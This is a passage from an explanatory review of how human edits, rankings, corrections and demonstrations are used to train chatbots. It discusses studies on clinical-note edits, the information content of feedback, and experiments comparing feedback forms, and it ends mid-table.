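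After supervised fine-tuning alone, the edit model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the loss weights every token equally, while human edits keep most of the original. In the boiling-water example, nine of the eleven tokens in the edited version also appear in the original, so a model that copies its input does badly only on the two that matter.

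To discourage copying, they trained a reward model on preference pairs. For each of 3,274 responses, they had a good edit and a bad one, in which an annotator had ignored the comments and made other changes. They paired the good edit with the bad edit and, separately, with the unchanged response. After a round of reinforcement learning with this reward model, the plain copying stopped.

The benefit to the final responses was small. The Arena Hard score rose by 0.6 points, to 87.0, well within the margin of error, and the AlpacaEval score fell by 1.6 points, to 62.8. Training on human edits as a whole may have helped on hard prompts. When the untrained Nemotron chatbot edited its own responses using the trained model's comments, it scored lower than the trained editor on Arena Hard, at 85.4, but higher on AlpacaEval, at 66.2. It also sometimes added remarks such as "Here's the edited response".

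### Edits that rely on information the model lacks

Training on an edit assumes that the model could have written the better version with the information it had. Suppose someone changes "about 90 °C" to "89.6 °C, as I measured this morning". The edit is accurate, but the chatbot didn't measure anything, so learning to reproduce the edit will teach it to make up thermometer readings.

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in medicine. Some doctors use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. The study used 30,000 of these drafts and their edits, with identifying details removed. The notes were from 2023 to 2026 and came from several American institutions and more than 50 specialties. The study looked at the section that gives the doctor's assessment and treatment plan.

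They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor may remember something from an earlier visit or have seen a test result that nobody mentioned aloud.

The estimate of 45.6% is uncertain because it relies on a small manual check. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing unsupported edits. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 encounters and judged that 80% of the flags were right, and the estimate is the product of those two figures. With a sample of only 20, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 52%, even if the reviewer made no mistakes. The calculation also leaves out any unsupported edits that the language model missed. It is still good evidence that such edits are common, though outsiders can't check it because the notes are private.

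From these notes and earlier studies, Jeong and colleagues developed a way to classify edits. They first split each revision into "atomic" edits, each made for a single reason, and then classify every one in three ways:

- Clinical edits change the medical content, for example by fixing an error or adding something the draft left out. Non-clinical edits change only format or style.
- A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it and ungrounded if it doesn't.
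- A global edit is one that most clinicians would make. A personal edit reflects the habits of one clinician or a small group.

An ungrounded edit can be correct, since doctors are supposed to add what they know to a note, but it is a bad example for a model that doesn't have the same information. Whether a personal edit is useful depends on who the model is for. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, the aim was to learn one user's preferences.

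### What happened when models trained on the edits

The real notes were confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset for their training experiments. They took 5,821 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of patient records. Three small language models read each patient's earlier notes and drafted a summary of the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of these edits and found all of them reasonable.

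The researchers fine-tuned each small model using its edited summaries as targets. They also tried two filters that used GPT-5.5 to classify the edits and undo unwanted ones. One filter undid ungrounded edits, and the other undid both ungrounded and personal edits. The table shows some results for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Training | Overlap with clinicians' medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims supported by the patient's notes (0 to 1) | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
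|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.900 | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 0.753 | 1.94 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 0.371 | 0.880 | 3.32 |

After training on all the edits, the model's summaries contained more of what clinicians would write, but also more that the patient's notes didn't support. Removing the ungrounded edits kept nearly all of the improvement and prevented most of the harm. The other two models also became less accurate after training on all the edits. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy score fell from 2.92 to 1.95, while Gemma 3 4B, which started with the lowest score, fell only from 2.32 to 2.14.

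A developer who only compared the model's summaries with the clinicians' would have missed the problem, because the results of that comparison improved. The researchers had even removed unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries before comparing them.

Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten admissions from the untrained model with those from the two trained models, judging only how well the patient's notes supported them. In eight of the ten cases, the untrained model's summary was better supported than the summary from the model trained on all edits. Compared with the summary from the model trained without ungrounded edits, it was better supported in one case, worse in three and about equal in six. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the automatic measures.

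Removing personal edits as well had mixed results. In the same check, the resulting model did better than the untrained model in five cases and worse in four. This is partly because the filter was poor at recognizing personal edits. GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases, which is about chance. The nurse practitioners themselves were unanimous on only 16. For grounded and ungrounded edits, the tagger agreed with clinicians 75% to 80% of the time, which was evidently enough to make the filter useful.

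Ordinary edits would probably do less harm than the experiment suggests. The simulated edits lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, and a busy doctor would probably add far less. Some of the additions may also have counted as ungrounded only because the database was missing the relevant notes. GPT-5.5 both made and filtered the edits, but the main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering.

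Five of the study's six authors list an affiliation with Abridge AI, which sells software that drafts clinical notes, and the company supports the sixth author's laboratory. A company that collects edits from its customers benefits if those edits turn out to be valuable training data. But the study also shows that using them carelessly can make a model less accurate.

The models also made more unsupported claims when Jeong and colleagues trained them on summaries that clinicians had written themselves, rather than edited. Any target text can have this effect if its author had information that the model lacks. Paid annotators often do, because some projects let them search the internet. If an annotator looks up a figure and adds it to a response, a chatbot without a search tool may learn to give precise figures whether or not it has the information to support them.

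Jeong and colleagues tested only training on target texts, but the other two signals have the same weakness. A preference pair would teach the model to prefer a summary with an unexplained test result to one without it. The cost signal would penalize the draft for omitting a result the model could not have known about.

### What editors leave unchanged

People who edit a response start from the model's choices and may keep some they would never have made themselves. An editor might correct the temperature in response B but keep its order and tone, and never think to mention air pressure. The edited version then shows what the editor was willing to accept, which may be quite different from what they would have written from scratch.

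The HelpSteer3 edits fit this description, since they kept most of the original tokens. Annotators also left uncorrected some faults that other people had pointed out. Each response had three comments, and an average of 2.3 remained after the team removed those that the annotators' summaries didn't address and those that called the response perfect.

This is only indirect evidence that the draft influenced the editors' judgement. They were told to act on the comments, and Wang and colleagues had already excluded responses bad enough to need rewriting, so the task itself partly required editors to keep most of the text. A proper test would have some people edit a draft and others answer the same prompt without one, and compare the results.

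If drafts do hold editors back, the effect on training depends on how the edits are used. A model trained on edited texts as targets will learn to reproduce what editors kept out of convenience as well as what they liked. Training on preference pairs of draft and edit is less affected, because text that appears in both versions mostly cancels out. In Misra and colleagues' theory, repeated rounds of editing bring the text steadily closer to the ideal, but only if every draft has some chance of becoming the ideal response. If editors never change a draft's overall structure, a better structure has no chance of appearing.

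An unedited response is even harder to interpret. The person may have found nothing wrong with it, but they may also have missed a mistake, lacked the time to fix it, or decided not to use the response. Annotators with tight time limits have a particular reason to leave a response unedited.

The three signals treat an unedited response differently:

- As a target, it becomes more likely, along with any mistakes in it.
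- As a preference pair, it has no effect. The two texts are identical, so the DPO loss is always 0.69 and provides nothing to learn from.
- As a cost, it counts as zero, the same as a perfect response.

Training a chatbot to minimize editing can therefore favour a false response over a true one. Suppose only one person in five notices the mistake in response B and corrects it, with an edit size of 0.2. The average edit size for response B is then 0.04. Now take a correct response, also ten tokens long, in which half of all readers replace one word because they don't like the style. Each of those edits has a size of 0.1, so the average is 0.05, which is higher than for the false response.

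Developers can reduce the problem by recording whether someone reviewed a response, for example by asking annotators to mark it as correct before moving on. This distinguishes approved responses from ones nobody checked, but it doesn't help if the person who approved response B was wrong about the boiling point.

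## How much information a ranking and a correction carry

A correction seems to carry more information than a ranking, because an annotator who edits a response supplies new words as well as a judgement. We can test this by measuring feedback in bits, the unit of information theory. The answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities the feedback can tell apart.

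### Counting the possibilities

A pairwise comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most 1 bit. Four responses can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The ranking yields six pairs, but it carries less than the 6 bits that six separate comparisons could, because 40 of their 64 possible patterns of results are circular and no ranking can produce those. The gap grows with the length of the ranking. Nine responses yield 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits.

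Suppose an annotator replaces one word in a 200-word response, choosing from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. With 200 places to make the change and 50,000 words to put there, 10 million edits are possible. Identifying one of them takes up to 23.3 bits, 7.6 for the place and 15.6 for the word. By this count, changing one word carries as much information as 23 comparisons. Writing the whole response from scratch could carry more than 3,000 bits.

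These are maximums, because they assume that every result is equally likely. A result with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so feedback that a model could have predicted carries little information. If the model already gives a 1-in-50 chance to the edit that changes "100" to "about 90", the edit carries 5.6 bits. Demonstrations also carry less than the maximum. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment with Reddit posts, GPT-3's average loss on the human summaries was 1.61 nats per token, or 2.3 bits. A 48-token summary therefore carried about 111 bits, compared with about 750 if 50,000 tokens had been equally likely at every position.

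### What noise does to a comparison

An annotator who sometimes picks the worse response supplies less than 1 bit per comparison. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), pairs of experts who compared the same research reports agreed 71.4% of the time. Suppose that each expert picks the better report with probability p and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

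p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714

The solution is p = 0.83, so each expert is right about 83% of the time. The information in one of their comparisons is then:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = 0.34 bit

About three such comparisons, each of a different pair, provide as much information as one flawless comparison. Three annotators judging the same pair provide only 0.67 bit, because their answers overlap.

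The figure of 0.34 depends on mistakes being independent and equally likely on every pair. If the experts instead always agreed on clear pairs and guessed on the rest, 43% of the pairs would be clear, and the average would be 0.43 bit, provided the developer could tell which pairs were clear. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, because they make annotators look more reliable than they are. For example, two annotators who both believe that water boils at 100 °C everywhere will agree on response B.

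### What an edit records besides quality

Many of the bits in a correction only record which of several equally good wordings the annotator chose. An annotator could fix response B with "about 90", "roughly 90", "close to 90" or "around 89". If 20 edits would work equally well, it takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits to identify the one the annotator made, and those bits carry no information about quality. A chatbot trained with the edited response as a target text learns this arbitrary choice along with everything else in the text.

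Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, measured how much people's corrections vary. Crowd workers corrected 52 short sentences from essays by language learners, with instructions to change only what was necessary. The researchers estimate that the average sentence has about 1,351 different corrections. Only one or two per sentence were each chosen by more than a tenth of people. Other workers judged even the rarest corrections to be valid 78% of the time.

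For example, two annotators corrected the sentence "This is especially to people who are overseas." One wrote "especially true for people" and the other "especially relevant to people". Choshen and Abend's averages imply that the choice of correction amounts to at most about 6 bits per sentence. Some of those bits may reflect differences in quality, since one valid correction can be better than another.

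Where an annotator makes an edit is also partly arbitrary. Choshen and Abend considered a corrector who never makes a mistake but varies as people do. Compared with ten human corrections of the same sentence, this corrector would change exactly the same words as at least one of them only about 54% of the time. That result comes from grammar exercises, which differ from chatbot responses. Fixing a wrong number probably leaves less freedom than repairing an awkward sentence, and rewriting a paragraph would leave much more.

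Other bits in a correction may concern facts the model could not have known, like the test results that doctors added to clinical notes. A useful measure therefore has to count only the information about what makes a response good.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a framework for this. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick good options but sometimes doesn't. They developed it for robots that learn what people want, but it also applies to chatbots. The probability that a person chooses option c from the set C is:

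P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The function ψ, called the grounding, maps an option to the behaviour it stands for. Here that behaviour is a response, and r is its reward. The constant β measures how reliably the person chooses well, and is unrelated to the β in DPO. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the best option. With two responses to choose from and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

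A developer who doesn't know the reward can start with several candidates and apply Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) × P(r)

Each candidate becomes more believable if it made the annotator's choice likely, and less believable if it made the choice unlikely. The forms of feedback differ in their options:

| Feedback | Options | What the choice implies if the annotator never errs |
|---|---|---|
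| Comparison | The two responses on the screen | The chosen response is at least as good as the other |
| Ranking of four | All four responses, then the remaining three, then the last two | Each response is at least as good as those below it |
| Correction | Every edit the annotator could make, including none | The edited response is at least as good as any other version within reach |
| Demonstration | Every response the annotator could write | The response is at least as good as all the others |

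The implications become stronger further down the table because the annotator passes over more options. They also become riskier, because the developer has to guess what the annotator considered when writing a correction or a demonstration, but knows exactly which responses the annotator saw in a comparison.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a simulated robot that crosses a room with a rug. The robot doesn't know whether people care about staying off the rug, keeping it clean or reaching a goal. If a person prefers a route around the rug to one over it, the robot can rule out that people like the robot to walk on the rug. It learns nothing about whether the goal matters, because both routes end there. A demonstration rules out much more, because the person could have shown a route that ended somewhere else. A correction to the robot's route is nearly as informative, but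 it also gives no information about whether the goal matters, because every corrected route still ends there. Similarly, an edit to a chatbot's response gives no information about any feature that every possible edit would have kept.

The framework also allows a more cautious reading of a correction, as a comparison between only the original and the improved version. This reading still uses the new text, but without assuming that the annotator found the best possible edit. It suits the "weak" users that Misra and colleagues simulated, who fixed only some of the faults in each draft.

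### Does the annotator value accuracy or brevity?

To see how the updating works, suppose a developer thinks an annotator is equally likely to value accuracy or brevity. If the annotator values accuracy, a response that states the right temperature has a reward of 2 and one that states the wrong temperature has a reward of 0. If the annotator values brevity, the reward falls by 0.5 for every word. The value of β is 1.

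The annotator first compares response A, which is correct and has 12 words, with response B, which is wrong and has 9. Someone who values accuracy would choose A with probability 0.88, and someone who values brevity with probability 0.18. The annotator chooses A, which raises the probability that they value accuracy from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.18), or 83%.

The annotator then edits response B. To keep the calculation short, suppose there are only four options. The formula gives these probabilities:

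| Edit to response B | If the annotator values accuracy | If the annotator values brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Change "100" to "about 90" | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Delete "always" | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Delete "At 3,000 metres" | 0.10 | 0.58 |

The annotator changes "100" to "about 90", which makes the response correct but one word longer. This edit is about nine times as likely from someone who values accuracy. The odds that the annotator values accuracy were 4.8 to 1 after the comparison, and the edit raises them to about 44 to 1, a probability of 98%.

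The edit was stronger evidence than the comparison, and by itself would have raised the probability from 50% to 90%. But neither could have supplied more than 1 bit about what the annotator values, because the developer was considering only two possibilities. The rest of the 23 bits that a one-word edit might carry are irrelevant to that question.

Before the annotator responds, the developer doesn't know how informative the feedback will be. Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing the form of feedback that would be most informative on average across the annotator's possible responses. In this example, the expected information is 0.39 bit for the comparison and 0.37 bit for the correction. The correction is no better on average because the annotator might leave the response alone or make an edit that reveals little. Different rewards or options would change these figures, but the example shows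 that asking for a correction isn't always more informative than asking for a comparison.

The comparison is useful here only because one of responses A and B is more accurate and the other is shorter. If the annotator had chosen between "About 90 °C" and response B, the correct response would also have been the shorter one. Both kinds of annotator would probably have picked it, and the probability that this one values accuracy would have fallen from 50% to 48%. A developer who samples pairs at random will get many comparisons that provide this little information.

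### Options the annotator never noticed

All these calculations assume that the annotator considered the same options as the developer. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when this is false. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

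Someone editing response B may care a great deal about accuracy but not know that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so changing "100" to "about 90" never occurs to them. The other three options in the table all leave the response wrong, so this editor considers them equally good and picks one at random. One time in three, they will delete "At 3,000 metres". A developer who assumes that the editor also considered the right temperature will calculate an 86% probability that the editor values brevity. A developer who knew which options the editor had considered would calculate 65%.

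Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grid worlds, where a robot learned from a person's demonstrated route. The median loss from a wrong assumption was zero, because the robot often behaved the same way anyway. The worst losses occurred when the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't, and the person had overlooked the best route. In the extreme case, the robot took the demonstrated route as evidence for the opposite of what the person wanted.

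In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route across lava. The robot inferred the person's preferences as if they had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, so its inference was badly wrong. The experiments used only demonstrations, but the same reasoning applies to corrections, because the developer can't see which edits an annotator considered.

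A ranking reduces this risk but does not remove it. The annotator sees both responses and so has a chance to consider each, but may still miss a false claim in one.

### What each form can and cannot express

A ranking can only order responses the model has already produced. This limit matters most when right answers are rare. Suppose the chatbot gets the boiling point right in one response in 20. A set of four responses will then include a right answer only 19% of the time. In the other 81% of rankings, training can't favour the right temperature, however carefully the annotator works.

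A correction doesn't have this limit, because the annotator can add content that the chatbot would almost never produce. It also shows where the fault is. If an annotator changes "100" to "about 90", the developer can tell that the number was the problem, which a preference for A over B doesn't show.

The difference is largest when the chatbot is missing a fact. Suppose it considers ten temperatures equally plausible. An editor who knows the right one can provide log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of useful information with a single edit. Getting the same information from comparisons that supply 0.34 bit each would take at least ten on average, and the chatbot would have to produce suitable responses to compare.

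One advantage of a ranking is that it covers the whole response, including faults that the annotator can recognise but couldn't repair. Many people can tell which of two explanations is clearer without being able to write the clearer one. A ranking also shows which of the chatbot's approaches to a question is worse. An edited response shows that one draft could be improved, but not how that draft compares with one based on a different idea.

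A correction covers only what the annotator noticed and chose to fix. If they leave "always" in response B, having them compare two versions that differ only in that word would show whether they approve of it.

A person's choice of which form of feedback to give can itself be evidence. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has decided against correcting it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough. Similarly, an annotator who could replace a response but edits it instead probably thinks most of it is worth keeping. Edits don't provide this evidence when the instructions require them.

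### Are corrections richer?

The best theoretical case for corrections comes from Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. They consider a learner who tries to find a hidden sequence of steps and receives feedback on each attempt. They measure the problem's difficulty, roughly, by the longest possible series of attempts in which each one still reveals something new. The table shows how this length grows with the number of steps, L, and the number of possible choices at each step, S. The last column gives an example with five steps and ten choices, ignoring constant factors.

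| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | A constant | 1 |

A learner told only whether the whole solution is right may have to try every combination of choices. If it is told where the first mistake is, it can work on one step at a time, though it may still have to try all ten choices at that step. A correction gives it the right choice for that step, so it doesn't have to search, and a demonstration gives it the whole solution at once.

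This result supports the claim that corrections carry more information than rankings, but under favourable conditions. The feedback has to be free of systematic error, and the learner has to be able to interpret it. The example also has only one right solution, so none of the information in a correction reflects an arbitrary choice between equally good wordings. An editor who confidently changed a right step to a wrong one would break the first condition.

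The table doesn't include rankings either. Its least informative feedback is a verdict of right or wrong, so the gap between 100,000 and 5 doesn't necessarily apply to comparisons. If only a complete solution has value, an annotator has no reason to prefer one failed attempt to another, so ranking failures is useless. But if annotators prefer the attempt that goes wrong later, comparisons can guide the learner step by step. Xu and colleagues also tested a learning algorithm on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, but those tests compared ways of using feedback rather than comparing corrections with rankings.

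The theory is based on the number of attempts, but developers pay for annotators' time. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment, choosing between two short summaries took about a minute. At 0.34 bit per comparison, that is about 1 bit in three minutes. A correction that takes three minutes is a better use of the time only if it reveals more than 1 bit about quality. An edit that supplies a missing fact should easily do so, but one that swaps one acceptable phrase for another probably won't.

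Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared rewards learned from different types of simulated feedback, mostly on tasks in which a simulated body learns to move. On the movement tasks, rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than those learned from comparisons. This is partly because the comparisons came directly from the true reward, while the corrections came from expert models trained on it. Metz and colleagues also converted each correction into a preference pair, which ignores all the other edits the expert could have made. The amount of information in a correction therefore depends on the training method as well as the annotator. However, a reward that matched the true one poorly could still train a capable agent.

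The more informative form of feedback can also change during training. Jeon and colleagues chose the form with the highest expected information at each stage. Demonstrations were best at first, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustments. If a chatbot usually gives the boiling point as 100 °C, an annotator needs to supply the right number. Once most of its responses give about 90 °C, they differ in how well they explain it, and an annotator can judge that by comparing two of them.

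## Experiments that compare the forms of feedback

Only an experiment can show how much each form of feedback improves a model, because information theory gives just an upper limit on the information a ranking or a correction can provide. A fair experiment would give each form the same amount of annotators' time, train the same model on the results in the same way, and have people other than the annotators judge the new responses. Most published experiments fail to meet at least one of these conditions, usually equal annotation time.

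### Marking passages against ranking responses

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test of another form of feedback against ranking. GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, which were demanding questions about a document, such as how to design a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. The small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each.

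Four annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in both responses, ticked their reasons on a list that included "It's too wordy", and then chose the better response. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones.

The same Llama model rewrote each response one disliked passage at a time, from beginning to end. Suppose an annotator marks "always" and "100 °C" in response B. The model first rewrites the sentence without "always" and then replaces the temperature, which gives a chain of three versions. The researchers made preference pairs from these chains in several ways and trained a separate copy of the model on each set of pairs.

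To compare the trained models, they used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. It is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where R is a model's rating:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Equal ratings mean each model should win half the time, and a 400-point lead means the stronger model should win 91% of the time. The intervals in the table are for each model's difference from the top model.

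| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites as targets | | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ranked pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| A sample of the stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
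| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | | 1629 |

The model trained on all the stepwise edits scores 169 points higher than the one trained on ranked pairs, so people should prefer its response 73% of the time. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the advantage could be large or almost nothing. With the AI judge, the figure is 81%, and the interval is much narrower.

Splitting the rewrite into steps added little. Stepwise edits beat full rewrites by 22 points, a win rate of 53% to 47%, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Having more pairs didn't matter much either, since cutting the stepwise edits from 1,303 to 277 lowered the score by only 14 points. Nearly all of the gain over ranking came from training on rewritten responses, whether or not the rewrite was split into steps.

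Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of responses when they marked passages, gave reasons and chose a winner, and 419 seconds when they only chose a winner. They probably spent most of that time reading the question, the document and two long responses. At these rates, an hour of work produces about 8.6 ranked pairs, or marks for about 16 full rewrites, because each pair has two responses to mark.

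The benefit of the 9% of extra time is the gap between the model trained on rankings, which scored 1465, and the two models that learned from marked passages, which scored 1612 and 1634. CH-Wang and colleagues instead weigh the extra time against the rise from 1612 to 1634, which is the wrong comparison because both of those models learned from marked passages.

### What else differed between the two conditions

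Because a model wrote every revision, the experiment compares ranking to human marks followed by automatic rewriting, rather than to human corrections. It also had no condition in which Llama rewrote its responses without any marks. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from the annotators, since people in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment often preferred a model's second attempt even when the model had received no comment.

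The training also differed, because each model trained on edits had supervised fine-tuning on the final rewrites before preference training, and the model trained on ranked pairs did not. This difference probably explains little of the gap by itself, since the fine-tuning alone barely changed the rating (1377 compared with 1383). But it may have helped preference training by making the model more likely to produce the rewritten texts.

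The team also chose the loss for each condition that worked best on separate validation data. DPO worked best for ranked pairs, and APO-down, a related loss better suited to pairs that differ only slightly, worked best for the edits. Training with DPO on the stepwise edits could make the model's output degenerate completely, which fits the earlier reports of trouble with near-identical pairs.

These experiments used very little data. The set of 277 pairs is much smaller than the one used for InstructGPT, so the results are weak evidence of how ranking performs at its usual scale. Four people made 263 comparisons using 40 prompts, or about 12 for each of the 21 possible pairings of the seven models. The AI judge made 2,898 comparisons and put the models in nearly the same order, which supports the order of the methods but not the exact gaps between them.

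The model had 8 billion parameters, and CH-Wang and colleagues say it's unknown whether the method would improve today's strongest models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* gives some reason for doubt. In that study, a language model stood in for the expert and wrote detailed feedback, which the researchers used to improve a reward model. Putting the feedback in the reward model's prompt helped with Qwen3-8B, but generally not with Anthropic's more capable Haiku 4.5, which already did much better with instructions alone. Fine-tuning on the feedback worked well with both.

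### Marking errors against correcting them

In an older translation study, *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) hired ten German speakers, most of them translation students, to work on sentences from TED talks that a program had translated from English. The annotators marked the wrong words in some sentences and wrote their own corrections for others.

A correction took 42 more clicks and keystrokes than a marking. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that it also took 42 seconds longer, so a marking took roughly 10 seconds and a correction 50. They conclude that markings required "several orders of magnitude" less effort, but by their own figures the gap was only a factor of about 5 in time and 20 in actions per character.

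They then trained the translation program on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. It learned either to reproduce the corrected sentences or to make unmarked words more likely and marked words less likely. The table shows the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn the program's output into an independent human translation, so lower is better.

| Training | Edits per 100 words |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6 |
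| All corrections | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 |
| All markings | 57.4 |
| Random markings | 58.1 |

The markings took about as much work as a fifth of the corrections, so the fair comparison is between those two. The markings did better, 57.4 to 57.9. When the researchers varied the amount of data, markings became the more efficient choice after about five and a half hours of annotation.

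These differences are small. Even random markings produced about two fifths of the improvement, so part of it did not come from the annotators' knowledge. Three bilingual judges also compared 120 translations from each trained program with those from the original program. They preferred the new translation in 49.1% of cases after training on all the corrections and in 43.0% after training on markings, but the corrections had taken five times as long as the markings.

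Annotators also behaved differently in the two tasks. They left 273 sentences, about a quarter of the total, with no marks, but only 3 with no corrections. People asked to correct a text apparently find something to change even in a good translation. Annotators still overlooked real errors. The program had turned the software name cadnano into "Caboano", and the wrong name remained after correction even though the English sentence was on the screen.

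A marking can't show that a word is missing or that the word order is wrong, and several annotators said they chose to correct in those cases. When annotators could choose for each sentence, they marked 61.9% of the time, yet 60% of them said they generally preferred correcting. Corrections were more consistent between annotators, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 compared with 0.20 for markings, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

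The program was a small network of a kind developers no longer use for this work, so the study is mainly useful for its measurements of people. Its annotators handled single sentences, which take seconds to read. A long chatbot response takes much longer to read, whichever form of feedback the annotator then gives, so the five-to-one ratio could shrink considerably.

### Written answers against preference pairs

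Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, kept the size of the dataset fixed and varied the proportions of demonstrations and preference pairs. They did more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, covering summarizing, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, results improved when most of the budget went to preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

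Dropping demonstrations altogether hurt performance, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often gave answers without working, and DPO penalised it for moving far from that behaviour. Training it first on demonstrations, using a tenth of the examples, taught it to work step by step, after which the preference pairs became useful.

The result depends on what each example costs. Raghavendra and colleagues cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written answer and $0.67 for a human comparison, which makes a written answer at most about 1.5 times as expensive. Annotators' times in experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Scheurer and colleagues suggest a larger gap, of about 2.5 to 3 times, which strengthens the case for preference pairs once the model has learned the basics. When Raghavendra and colleagues simulated written answers costing ten times as much as comparisons, written answers were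 worthwhile only on small budgets. Only their summarization and helpfulness data involved human annotators, and the rest was synthetic.

Targets were also needed in a translation experiment where the data consisted of edits. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a multilingual model on human corrections of machine translations, using them as targets, as preference pairs, or both. For English-to-Russian translation, the model's automatic quality score out of 100 rose from 65.1 to 93.6 with targets but only to 72.9 with preference pairs. Before training, the model had often translated its instructions instead of the text, and training on the pairs did little to teach it the task.

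Training on targets first and then on a combination of both losses reached 94.8. This agrees with Misra and colleagues' results with simulated users, where the two signals often worked better together. For German, which the model could already translate well, all the methods scored between 97.0 and 97.6. Neither study included human rankings.

Berger and colleagues also describe an experiment from 2018 in which people gave translations either five-point ratings or pairwise preferences. The ratings were more reliable, and a translation system trained with them did better. The advantage of ranking over rating may therefore not hold outside chatbots, particularly when people compare two translations and one is more fluent but the other more faithful.

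### Choosing a form to suit the prompt

Jeon and colleagues proposed asking for whichever feedback should be most informative. *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this idea, called DAIF, on language models. DAIF chooses between three forms of feedback: a critique, which the chatbot uses to revise its own answer; a refinement, or rewritten answer; and a preference between two of the chatbot's answers. Each form produces a pair of texts, one better than the other.

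The most useful pair is one that the current chatbot can't put in order but an ideal chatbot could. Yu and colleagues measure this as the difference between two entropies:

information gain = H(current chatbot's choice) − H(ideal chatbot's choice)

If the current chatbot gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being the better one, the first entropy is 1 bit. If the ideal chatbot would put the chances at 90% and 10%, the second entropy is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

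A developer can't calculate this before collecting the feedback. So the researchers collected all three forms for 500 prompts and looked for something they could measure in advance. They chose perplexity, which measures how uncertain the chatbot was as it wrote its answer. A perplexity of 2 means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had chosen between two equally likely tokens each time.

Critiques did slightly better on the third of prompts with the lowest perplexity, refinements on the middle third, and preferences on the highest third. A plausible reason is that a chatbot can fix its own answer to a question it handles confidently, while two attempts at a harder question are more likely to differ in quality.

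The team applied this rule to 30,000 prompts and trained Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, with both PPO and DPO. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Feedback | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Critiques only | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Refinements only | 3.62 | 3.60 |
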